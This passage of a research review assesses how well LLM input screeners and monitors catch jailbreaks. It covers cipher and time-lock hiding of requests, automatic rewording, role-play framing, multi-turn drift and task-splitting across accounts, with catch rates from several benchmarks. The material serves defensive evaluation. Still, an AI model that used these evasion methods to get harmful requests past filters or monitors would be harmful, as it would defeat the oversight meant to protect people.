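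They conclude that developers should treat harmful use as a security problem, not only as a text classification problem. That would mean monitoring users and restricting access to tools and data, as well as screening messages. They agree that better classifiers can make attacks harder.

### Filters weaker than the model they protect

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea of safety-capability parity into a theorem. The theorem concerns a filter that runs much faster than the language model behind it. It assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers find plausible. A time-lock puzzle is a problem that someone can set quickly but nobody else can solve without a long series of calculations.

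The best-known version uses repeated squaring. The setter multiplies two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and chooses a starting number *r*. The solver must square *r* a total of *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time, to reach *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*. As far as anyone knows, the solver must do these steps one after another. But the setter knows the primes, so they can first reduce the exponent 2^*t* to its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

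For example, suppose *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, so *n* is 77. The solver starts with 2 and squares ten times modulo 77 to get 16. The setter divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2^4 = 16 directly. With primes hundreds of digits long and a very large *t*, the setter still finishes almost at once, but the solver needs a long time.

The theorem applies to any source of varied, harmless prompts that the filter has to let through. For each such source, there is a language model, and a way of writing prompts that make it produce harmful outputs, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The proof constructs these prompts by hiding a harmful request inside a puzzle and disguising the puzzle as the random choices behind an ordinary piece of text. Only the model has enough time to recover and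 solve the puzzle.

The theorem shows only that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues construct one that looks for hidden puzzles in its prompts, solves them and obeys what it finds. They concede that this behaviour may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, citing a flaw in Ethereum contracts that cost over $60 million in 2016. They also argue that an outside party who can't inspect a model needs a filter that works for any model. This is a good reason not to rely on a filter alone for a model of unknown origin, but it applies much less to a developer screening prompts for a model it trained itself.

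They also prove stronger versions, in which the filter fails even if it has much more computing power than the model. In these versions, the model cooperates with malicious users, for example by sharing a secret key with them. These versions would matter if someone had planted a back door in the model, but an ordinary jailbreak doesn't involve one.

The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds small experiments that use simple ciphers in place of real puzzles. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the jailbreaks when they were unenciphered and up to 88% when they were enciphered. These results show that encoding a jailbreak can get it past a weak filter, as Wei and colleagues predicted. They don't test the theorem, because a simple cipher takes very little computation to undo, and a filter could decode it if its developers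 had prepared for it.

A related attack worked on commercial chatbots, but accounts differ on what it defeated. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that a team led by Jaiden Fairoze used a substitution cipher to get past the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Ball and colleagues describe the same work as defeating safety mechanisms inside the models. If they are right, the attack's success is evidence of mismatched generalisation in those models, but little evidence about separate screeners.

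The magazine's headline also claims more than the proof about input filters, which requires the filter to be substantially weaker than the model. Many real screeners are that much weaker. Ball and colleagues note that Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than models like GPT-5, and that a very large guard model would be slow and expensive. Llama-3-8B would also be weak enough if a developer used it to protect a flagship model. Taking 25 votes wouldn't change this, because the puzzle requires one long calculation, which 25 short evaluations can't replace.

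But DATDP can also use the same model as evaluator and target. If both can reason for equally long, the evaluator isn't weaker and the theorem about input filters doesn't apply. In the 2025 version of their paper, Ball and colleagues question the point of an equally powerful filter, since a trustworthy one could simply replace the original model. DATDP's results suggest that a second copy of a model can be useful even though it's no more powerful or trustworthy than the first, because Llama as evaluator blocked nearly all the prompts that had jailbroken it.

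Ball and colleagues also consider filters that rewrite prompts, much like the rewording step that Armstrong and colleagues propose. They prove that these filters can also fail if the hidden message survives the kinds of edits the filter makes. This proof, too, relies on a specially constructed model. With an ordinary target, rewording might well destroy a cipher or an optimised string, but a fluent cover story could keep its meaning.

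These proofs show that some harmful prompts will get past certain filters, but not what fraction of real attackers' prompts would get past, or how much work it would take to find one that does.

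## How well do screeners catch other kinds of single-message attack?

Armstrong and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as one of DATDP's two evaluator models, and it caught more than 99.8% of the Best-of-N prompts. In a separate benchmark with a much wider range of jailbreaks, it caught 89.6%. Other screeners did far worse on particular attack families.

This and most of the other evidence comes from static tests, in which a tester tries a fixed set of attack prompts on a screener without adjusting them to get past it.

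### General models as screeners

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) asked six general-purpose models whether each prompt in their BELLS benchmark was harmful, and ran five specialised screeners on the same prompts. BELLS contains 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 jailbreaks, all single text messages. Some jailbreaks alter the text with ciphers or inserted symbols. Others put the request inside a story or a role. The rest come from PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewording a request to get it past another.

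| Screener | Jailbreaks caught | Plain harmful requests caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% |
| Grok 2 | 89.0% | 84.0% | 7.2% |
| GPT-4 | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.7% | 80.7% | 11.5% |
| Mistral Large | 64.4% | 87.0% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.5% | 76.4% | 0.7% |
| LLM Guard (specialised) | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| NeMo (specialised, runs on GPT-3.5) | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% |
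| Lakera Guard (specialised) | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| LangKit (specialised) | 54.9% | 23.6% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard (specialised) | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% |

The published table has the headings of the two catch rates reversed, almost certainly by mistake. Its "adversarial" column matches the paper's separate breakdown of plain requests by subject.

LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught many jailbreaks but hardly any plain harmful requests. They seem to respond more to the wording of familiar jailbreaks than to the harm, and they failed on simple encodings, which hide that wording. The general models did well on attacks that used stories or roles but struggled with PAIR's rewordings. This fits the conflicting-demands argument, which is weakest for fluent rewordings.

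Some of Claude's misses are probably disagreements about what counts as harmful. It caught every plain request about malware or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but only 70% of those about disinformation and 20% of those for risky expert advice. DATDP's Llama evaluator similarly passed two requests for one-sided political articles.

DATDP might catch more than 89.6% of these jailbreaks with the same model, because BELLS asked each model a short question without DATDP's step-by-step reasoning, repeated votes or search for trickery.

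*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is a larger comparison with newer models. It covers 33 screeners, including prompted versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers made its 6,406 jailbreak prompts by applying 13 techniques, such as encoding, translation and role-play, to 720 plain requests. A hundred of those requests are harmless, so a screener that flags prompts only because they use these techniques will produce false positives.

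General models still had a lower median false positive rate than specialised screeners, and a higher median catch rate on three of the four jailbreak datasets. On plain harmful requests, the best specialised screeners had caught up with the best general models, and both caught 93 to 96%. Within a family of models, the more capable ones didn't reliably catch more. Mariaccia and colleagues had concluded in 2025 that detection depended mainly on general ability, but the newer results suggest that this is too simple.

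Waibl and colleagues didn't check whether their jailbreaks worked on any target. They argue that a screener should block anything that could be dangerous, whether or not it would have succeeded. That is a reasonable policy, but it means some of the jailbreaks blocked in their results would have failed anyway.

*SelfDefend* (2024), an earlier design, is structured much like DATDP, with a second "shadow" model that checks requests for the target model. The developers also trained the shadow model further to improve it. They report that the system is effective against a wide range of jailbreaks and rarely affects normal queries. These results are encouraging for the general design, but they are the developers' own, and the extra training makes the shadow model partly a guard model.

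### Role-play and professional framing

A role-play jailbreak asks the target to answer as a character. Professional framing presents a request as part of someone's job or studies. With either method, a fluently stated request may no longer look forbidden to the screener.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 800 were harmful prompts from public collections, mostly jailbreaks that people had shared online, and 500 were ordinary conversation openers. Young wrote the remaining 145 for the study and labelled 135 of them harmful and 10 harmless. Each guard model classified each prompt once.

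Qwen3Guard-8B, from Alibaba, had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, from IBM, fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that developers should choose guards mainly by how well they generalise to new prompts rather than by overall accuracy.

The share of attacks caught varied greatly with the framing. Taken together, the guards caught 3% of the 28 requests framed as corporate business and 23% of the 47 framed as research. They caught 43 to 45% of the jailbreaks from two public collections, which include many role-play prompts. On the plain requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, they caught 72 to 91%, depending on the subject.

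The 500 harmless prompts in the public set complicate its comparison with the new prompts. A guard that passes almost everything will get those right and score well on the public set. We can use Young's totals to separate out the harmful prompts. The last column below gives ranges because the study doesn't report how many of the ten harmless new prompts each guard judged correctly.

| Guard model | Public prompts judged correctly | New prompts judged correctly | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
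|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | about 48% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | about 49% | 19–26% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | about 59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | about 33% | 24–32% |
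| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

The three strongest guards caught more than 80% of the harmful public prompts but half or fewer of the new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its apparent gap of 26 points comes almost entirely from the harmless prompts.

Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's results also show why a small gap is a poor reason to choose a guard. It caught about half the harmful prompts in both sets and misjudged about a third of the harmless prompts. A screener that flipped a coin for every message would have no gap. LlamaGuard-3-1B has the same problem. It did best on the business prompts, catching 25%, but misjudged 36% of the harmless prompts.

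Granite's score also depends partly on how Young counted unclear replies. The paper reports that the guard caught 49.9% of harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%. The remaining replies apparently could not be read as a verdict, and they were not counted as catches. If a developer blocked those messages too, the guard would catch far more harmful prompts, but it would also block about a third of the harmless ones.

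Some of the unclear replies answered the request instead of judging it. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did this in 11.1% of its replies and Nemotron-Safety-8B in 13.6%. In one case, Granite wrote a fake news story about coffee making people immortal. Young counted these replies with an automatic test for long, conversational answers and checked only a sample by hand, so the percentages are approximate. Young describes this "helpful mode" as a new way to obtain harmful content. In most systems, though, the user never sees the screener's reply, so the greater danger is that the software lets the message through when the screener gives no verdict. An LLM evaluator could fail in the same way, since it is also a chat model and can respond to the message as a request.

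### How far to trust the new prompts

Young used only 145 new prompts and gives a margin of error of about 8 points for each guard's accuracy on them, which is much too small to explain Qwen3Guard's fall. The figures for individual styles are far less certain because several are based on ten prompts each.

The labels are a bigger concern, because some of the samples Young lists from each category look harmless. One is a question about which household chemicals people should never mix. In another, a customer who missed a return deadline after a death in the family asks for a refund. Young counts letting such prompts through as an error. The annotators agreed closely with one another, but passing the question about chemicals is arguably correct. Young also chose attack styles that seemed likely to work, so the set doesn't represent what real attackers send.

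Llama Guard's low scores may partly reflect how Young tested it. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught only 21.8% of all the harmful prompts, but when Luo and Han used Llama Guard 3 to screen outputs, it reduced successful attacks by 67% on average. The tasks differ, but a guard that bad at recognising harm would be unlikely to do so well at screening outputs. Young gave the guards instructions in a system prompt and sorted their replies partly by keywords, which may not suit a model trained on its own input format. Changing the instructions shifted ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy by up to 20.7 points, but Young didn't run that check on LlamaGuard-3-8B.

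The results may also depend on which public jailbreaks are tested. Some tell a model that it has no restrictions, without asking for anything harmful. Llama Guard sorts messages into hazard categories, so it could reasonably label such a prompt safe. A screener like DATDP, which also checks for trickery, should catch these prompts more easily.

### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

A guard can do well on public prompts because its developers trained it on them, or on near copies. This is called benchmark contamination. Young suspects it in Qwen3Guard's case but says the study can't prove it. The new prompts also differ from the public ones in style, so prompts with professional framing may just be harder for the guard to catch. A tester would need new prompts written in the old styles to tell the two explanations apart.

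Young also gave Qwen3Guard seven different sets of instructions, and its accuracy varied by only 1.0 point. This stability is weak evidence of how a screener will handle unfamiliar attacks, since Qwen3Guard also had the largest fall in accuracy on new prompts. That fall is hard to reconcile with Young's view that the stability is a sign the guard had learned general concepts of harm.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses a stricter design, training a classifier on all but one dataset and testing it on the one left out. It covers about 105,000 prompts in 18 datasets, two of which it treats as one because both come from games with the same password-protection instructions. Of the resulting 17, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so with a random split of all the prompts, a classifier could score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Leaving out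 a whole dataset prevents this because the classifier has not been trained on any prompts from the dataset used to test it.

*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) compared 18 defences on a broad mix of malicious and harmless datasets. Performance varied significantly with the style of jailbreak. On datasets unlike those used in development, simple baselines did about as well as many of the most advanced defences. The paper attributes failures on new attacks to the narrow range of jailbreaks that developers use to build defences.

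This may favour DATDP, whose evaluators had no special training as screeners. But the makers of Claude and Llama may have used well-known jailbreaks to train those models to refuse, so an LLM evaluator could also catch these more easily than new ones.

### One filter against five attacks

Luo and Han show most clearly how unevenly a single filter can perform. They ran five attacks against two older target models, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5, using the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Don't Say No (DSN) adds a string of characters that a computer search found to provoke an answer. The "Adaptive" attack combines such a string with a fixed template. Despite its name, nobody tuned it against the screeners in this test. Refusal suppression adds rules that discourage the target from refusing. SequentialBreak places the request among other items, such as a list of questions. ReNeLLM uses a language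 model to reword the request and place it inside a different task.

The table gives the share of requests on which each attack still succeeded with a filter in place. Where results differed between the two targets, it gives both.

| Input filter | DSN | Adaptive | Refusal suppression | SequentialBreak | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93–94% | 100% | 92–94% | 100% | 91–95% |
| Perplexity filter | 1–2% | 100% | 92–94% | 100% | 94–96% |
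| Prompt Guard 2 | 60–71% | 0% | 0% | 57–59% | 94–96% |
| WildGuard | 3% | 0% | 2% | 23–26% | 60–72% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 17–18% | 17–18% | 16–17% | 26–30% | 62–64% |
| All four | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6–7% | 10–21% |

Prompt Guard 2, a small Meta classifier with 86 million parameters, stopped two of the attacks completely but made no difference to ReNeLLM. If Luo and Han had tested it only on refusal suppression, it would have looked perfect. DATDP's results on BoN could be misleading in the same way, although its evaluators are much more capable than Prompt Guard 2.

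OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b let through 16 to 18% of the successes from each of three quite different attacks. It may have passed mostly the same requests each time because it didn't classify them as harmful. Luo and Han acknowledge that some of the requests may no longer break safety policies. If so, changing the guard's written policy would help more than improving jailbreak detection.

In these figures, a request counts as a success if any of several tries worked, so they aren't leak rates. The number of tries ranged from 5 for refusal suppression to 80 for ReNeLLM, which explains some of ReNeLLM's advantage. But Prompt Guard 2 barely affected ReNeLLM even when Luo and Han limited the attack to 20 tries per request.

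### Rewording and persuasion

ReNeLLM was the hardest attack for every filter except the perplexity filter, which stopped almost none of the prompts from four of the five attacks. It is hard to catch for the same reason as professional framing, because the reworded request is fluent and its purpose is less obvious. In BELLS, the hardest type of jailbreak for the general models was PAIR, which also uses a language model to reword requests. Automatic rewording therefore seems especially hard for both guard models and LLM evaluators to catch.

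Persuasion adds a reason for the target to help, such as an appeal to authority or emotion. Luo and Han tested an attack with 40 persuasion techniques, but only on models with no added defences. Within 80 tries it succeeded on 41% of requests against GPT-4o and 3% against Claude Sonnet 4. These rates measure how well the models themselves resist persuasion, so we can't infer from them how well a screener would recognise it.

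### Machine-optimised text

Attacks such as DSN add strings that make it harder for a screener to meet the condition that small changes mustn't flip its verdict. These strings are often meaningless, which makes them easy to notice. The perplexity filter reduced DSN's success rate to 1 or 2% but did nothing against the Adaptive attack, probably because the filter averages over the whole message and the fluent template outweighs the odd string.

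WildGuard reduced the success rate of both attacks to 3% or less. This suggests that a screener can judge a request correctly despite an added string, much as DATDP does despite scrambled letters. But the attackers had optimised these strings to affect a target model, not to mislead WildGuard.

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of more than 100,000 safe and unsafe examples from the written policies of companies, regulators and professional bodies, and tested 19 screeners on it. For the adversarial test, they kept only unsafe examples that all five of the strongest screeners had caught. They then added text meant to distract or instruct a screener, and used feedback from a model to improve that text automatically.

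| Screener | Previously caught examples that now got through |
|---|---|
| WildGuard | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o-based evaluator | 64.5% |
| Aegis Defensive | 67.7% |
| MDJudge 2 | 77.6% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 92.8% |

The GPT-4o-based evaluator, which the paper calls LLM Guard, is the closest of these to DATDP. It doesn't appear to be the same product as the LLM Guard in BELLS. It caught every example before the researchers added any text, so the added text alone made it miss almost two thirds of them. This is evidence that a capable general model can be unreliable as a screener when an attacker writes text to fool it as well as the target model. The researchers used feedback to improve the text, which makes the test harder than an ordinary static one, but they did not necessarily tune the attack to each screener separately.

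Even without added text, the screeners' catch rates varied widely by subject. The GPT-4o-based evaluator caught 90.2% of unsafe examples about cybersecurity but only 33.1% of those about insecure or biased code. WildGuard's rate ranged from 50.3% to 90.2%. Many of the lower figures are for breaches of professional rules rather than the dangerous requests in HarmBench, so they probably exaggerate how often a screener would miss a serious request. In the part of the dataset based on European AI rules, the added text also worked less often on examples of uses the rules ban outright.

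### Translated, encoded and hidden requests

Translation and encoding can make it harder for the evaluator to read everything the target can read. Luo and Han tested translation into nine languages, again without added defences. Within 36 tries, it succeeded on 95% of requests against GPT-3.5 but on none against GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. A translated jailbreak is therefore most likely to work on older or smaller targets. The screener in front of such a target still needs to understand the language. Young tested only English but cites earlier work in which guards did consistently worse in other languages.

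Waibl and colleagues had trouble even producing test prompts in less common languages. They translated their requests with a language model, and 74 translations still failed a quality check after five attempts. Poor translations could make a screener look better or worse than it is, because a garbled request is harder to recognise but also less likely to work on the target model.

Specialised and general screeners differ greatly on encoded text. Some of the specialised screeners in BELLS caught almost none of the requests encoded in Base64, while the general models were less affected. This agrees with the cipher experiments by Ball and colleagues. An evaluator such as Claude can probably handle common encodings, but a small model like Llama-3-8B may not decode them as reliably as it reads scrambled letters.

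SequentialBreak leaves the harmful request readable but places it among harmless material. The attack still succeeded on about a quarter of requests when WildGuard was used as a filter. DATDP's step-by-step reasoning might help it find the one harmful item, but none of the BoN prompts hid a request this way, so this hasn't been tested on them.

### Images and audio

A text-only screener can't read a request in a picture or a recording. A developer has to convert the input to text first or use a screener that accepts the same formats as the target. Conversion could fail on the distorted images and recordings that Best-of-N uses, and if the target can still interpret them, the screener is judging less than the target receives.

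BELLS, BELLS-O, CASCADE and Young's study all used text only, so their catch rates say nothing about images or audio.

### Combining screeners

Different screeners often miss different attacks, so Luo and Han tested combinations in which any one screener could block a message. Prompt Guard 2 alone reduced attack success by an average of 54.0% across the five attacks, and WildGuard alone by 79.9%. Together they reduced it by 86.7%. Adding gpt-oss-safeguard-20b increased the reduction to 94.2%.

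Combining input and output screens helped more. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, used as output screens, cut ReNeLLM's success rate to about 10%, because the harmful answer was easier to recognise than the disguised request. But SequentialBreak still succeeded on more than half of the requests. Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, used as input screens, were better against SequentialBreak, which succeeded on about 20% of requests, but worse against ReNeLLM, which succeeded on about 50%. With both pairs in place, ReNeLLM succeeded on 4% of requests and SequentialBreak on 16 to 20%.

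Luo and Han's strongest recommended combination also adds a reminder to the target to behave responsibly and a third output screen. It reduced attack success by 97.4% on the original targets. They then repeated the test with 200 HarmBench requests on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and found reductions of 100% and 96.3%. The false positive rate on XSTest was about 8%.

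This supports using DATDP as one layer among several. It doesn't show that just any combination would work, because Luo and Han chose their combinations using the same five attacks they reported results for. The tests on newer models used new requests and targets but the same attacks.

### Comparing the results

The figures below come from tests that differ in their prompts, targets and definitions of success. "Caught" is the share of harmful prompts blocked, and "attack succeeded" is the attack success rate over all allowed tries.

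| Attack family | Screener | Result | Test size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled text (BoN) | DATDP with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% caught | 4,635 prompts |
| Mixed jailbreaks (BELLS) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, short question | 89.6% caught | over 5,000 prompts |
| Public jailbreaks, many with role-play | Young's guard models combined | 43–45% caught | 700 prompts |
| Research framing | Young's guard models combined | 23% caught | 47 prompts |
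| Corporate framing | Young's guard models combined | 3% caught | 28 prompts |
| Automatic rewording (ReNeLLM) | Prompt Guard 2 | attack succeeded on 94–96% | 100 requests, up to 80 tries |
| Automatic rewording (ReNeLLM) | WildGuard | attack succeeded on 60–72% | 100 requests, up to 80 tries |
| Optimised string (DSN) | WildGuard | attack succeeded on 3% | 100 requests, up to 15 tries |
| Request hidden among others (SequentialBreak) | WildGuard | attack succeeded on 23–26% | 100 requests, up to 36 tries |
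| Text added to mislead a screener | GPT-4o-based evaluator | 35.5% caught | only examples it had caught before |
| Encoded text (Base64) | Some specialised screeners in BELLS | almost none caught | part of the BELLS set |

The rows for ReNeLLM, DSN and SequentialBreak can't be compared with the catch rates, because the target may refuse a prompt that the screener misses, while repeated tries give the attacker more chances. These three rows can be compared only roughly with one another, since the number of tries differs. The row for added text starts from examples that the evaluator had already caught, so the evaluator's overall catch rate on such attacks would be lower still. Young's three rows share a method and can be compared with one another, but the two for professional framing are based on few prompts, with debatable labels.

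The first two rows are the most comparable because they use the same evaluator model. But they differ in their instructions, number of votes and underlying requests, so we can't attribute the ten-point difference to the attacks alone.

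## What if the harm is not visible in the message being screened?

The attacks in these static tests all put the harmful request in a single message, however well they disguised it. An attacker can also avoid putting the harm in any one message, by moving a conversation towards a forbidden subject in small steps, or by dividing a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions and asking them separately, perhaps from several accounts. In other attacks the user is honest, and the harmful instruction arrives later, in a document or web page that the target model opens.

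All of these attacks break the condition that the harm must be visible in the message under review. If DATDP missed them, the cause would be missing information rather than poor judgement, and a better evaluator wouldn't help. A tester can check which of the two caused a failure by giving the evaluator the missing material, such as the earlier messages. If it then recognises the harm, it only lacked information, but if it still misses the harm, the evaluator itself needs improving.

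### Conversations that drift

An attacker might start with general questions about a subject and ask for slightly more each time. The last message may be only "go into more detail on that", which could be harmless or harmful depending on what came before.

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reports that skilled people hired by the company Scale AI to try multi-turn attacks against four defences succeeded markedly more often than six automated attacks did. Scale AI published their successful jailbreaks, a set of 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because programs such as Crescendo can run the whole conversation automatically and newer work tests detectors on conversations as well as on single prompts.

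Some of those detectors do poorly. *SpecGuard* (2026) compares several, including SelfDefend, on two sets of conversations. SelfDefend's second model checks requests much as DATDP's evaluator does. It caught 68% of the harmful conversations in one set and 59% in the other, with false positive rates of 11.5% and 23.8%. Circuit breaking, which changes the target model, caught about 80% in both sets with fewer false positives. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing detector, who had little reason to make SelfDefend perform as well as possible.

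Screeners can also flag an attack too late. In *SafeDream* (2026), guard models that judged each turn separately flagged attacks only after harmful content had appeared.

The cleanest evidence on whether reading more of the conversation helps a detector comes from *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), which ran one detector twice on the same recorded conversations, first on only the current user message and then on all the user's messages so far. A conversation counted as flagged if any turn set off the detector. Reading all the messages reduced the share of harmful conversations missed from 6.3% to 4.2% and the false positive rate from 51.2% to 22.0%. The percentages imply 142 harmful and 82 harmless conversations, so the detector caught only three more attacks but raised 24 fewer false alarms.

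False alarms add up quickly when one flagged message is enough to flag the whole conversation. If a screener wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless 20-message conversations. Earlier messages can help the screener recognise that an odd-sounding question is harmless.

But a monitor that reads the whole conversation can still raise many false alarms. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested monitors on about 1,000 ordinary, user-shared ChatGPT conversations. One monitor flagged 11.6% or 20.0% of them, depending on which version of a benchmark the researchers had used to set its threshold. A simpler monitor flagged all 120 conversations in an earlier sample when its threshold was set on one dataset, and none of the 1,000 when it was set on another. A developer would therefore need to set the threshold on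 conversations like those its own users have.

Attackers can also adjust as the conversation goes on, and *HE-Guardrail* (2026) warns that even guards covering a whole session remain quite vulnerable to this.

### One task, several innocent questions

Suppose a town runs a treasure hunt, and its tourist chatbot must not help anyone win. The prize is in a locker whose code combines the year the town hall was built, the number of steps in the church tower and the number of the bus to the harbour. A player uses a different account to ask the chatbot for each fact. In the same week, tourists ask the same questions for ordinary reasons.

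| Question | Tourists who ask it | Screener's danger score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| When was the town hall built? | 50 | 2 |
| How many steps does the church tower have? | 20 | 5 |
| Which bus goes to the harbour? | 80 | 1 |

The screener can stop the player by blocking any one of the three questions. If it blocks every message that scores 5 or more, it stops the player but also turns away 20 tourists. With any higher threshold, everyone gets through. A better evaluator might give the questions different scores, but it would still have to give the same words the same score, whether the player or a tourist sent them.

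*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves how far a screener can reduce the attacker's success in such a case by blocking harmless requests. The proof assumes that the attacker tries only once and that nothing the service can see distinguishes the attacker from honest users. For a single task, the attacker's lowest possible success rate is then 1 − *b*/*d*, where *b* is the average number of harmless requests the screener blocks and *d* is the number of harmless requests for the least popular piece. Here *d* is 20, so if the screener tosses a coin at the start of the week to decide whether to block the church question, it turns away 10 tourists on average and leaves the player a 50% chance of success.

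These questions are a harmless version of the mosaic prompts that Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues described in 2023. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) measured how much a real screener lets through. They used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe when asked directly. A small attacking model broke each question into parts, sent the parts to a larger model and used the replies to choose an answer. Llama Guard 3 screened both the parts and the replies. For comparison, the attacking model also used PAIR to reword the questions.

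They scored each attack by how much it raised the attacking model's confidence in the right answer. If *p* is its confidence before the attack and *q* is its confidence after, the leakage is *q* × log(*q*/*p*). With natural logarithms, a rise from 25% to 80% gives a leakage of about 0.93.

| Attacking model | Method | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack, biology | Flags per attack, chemistry |
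|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Splitting | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B | Rewording (PAIR) | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Llama-8B | Splitting | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Llama-8B | Rewording (PAIR) | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

Splitting leaked more than rewording and set off the screener less often, although the difference in leakage for Mistral on chemistry could be chance. An attack usually took six exchanges, so even one flag per attack is a low rate. Screening the replies didn't solve the problem, because each reply was also acceptable on its own.

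The questions came from WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge, and may be a poor stand-in for real misuse. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions without refusing. An attacker doesn't need to split a question that the target will answer anyway. Brown and colleagues therefore wrote 50 harder biology questions that Claude refused and that weak models usually got wrong. They then used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to attack stronger models, with up to 12 calls per question.

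| Target model | Asked directly | Crescendo (drifting conversation) | Best single-message jailbreak | Improved splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 13.0% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 20.7% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 53.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 86.0% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

The figures are the share of questions answered correctly. GPT-5 resisted jailbreaks far better than the other models, so splitting gained the most on GPT-5. But the questions were multiple-choice, so an attacker guessing among four options would get about a quarter right. The "correct" answers are also just the ones several strong models agreed on.

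The same study measured how well Llama Guard 3 picked out harmful prompts, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the pieces of split questions. Further training on examples of these attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76, but the pieces remained harder to detect than the jailbreaks.

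### Reading an account's history

If all the questions come from one account, a screener can check them together. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tried this on simulated users with 10 to 400 messages each. Their screener kept up to 30 of a user's most suspicious messages and evaluated them as a group. Keeping only the latest messages would have let an attacker push the harmful ones out by asking many innocent questions.

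With Llama-3-70B as the evaluator, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With Llama Guard 3, a smaller model specially trained for the task, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Both were given the same history, so the results still depend on how well the evaluator judges what it is given. Padding the history with innocent questions considerably increased false positives for every evaluator.

An attacker can avoid this screener by using several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against thirty targets and divided the work into small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic identified the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

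Their own monitor tries to do this automatically. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a request looks suspicious, or its group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the related conversations together. They tested the monitor on simulated attacks in which one model divided a hacking exercise among several others, each of which received only its own part. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests.

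| Harmless conversations per harmful one | What the monitor reads | Campaigns caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Related conversations across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Related conversations across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

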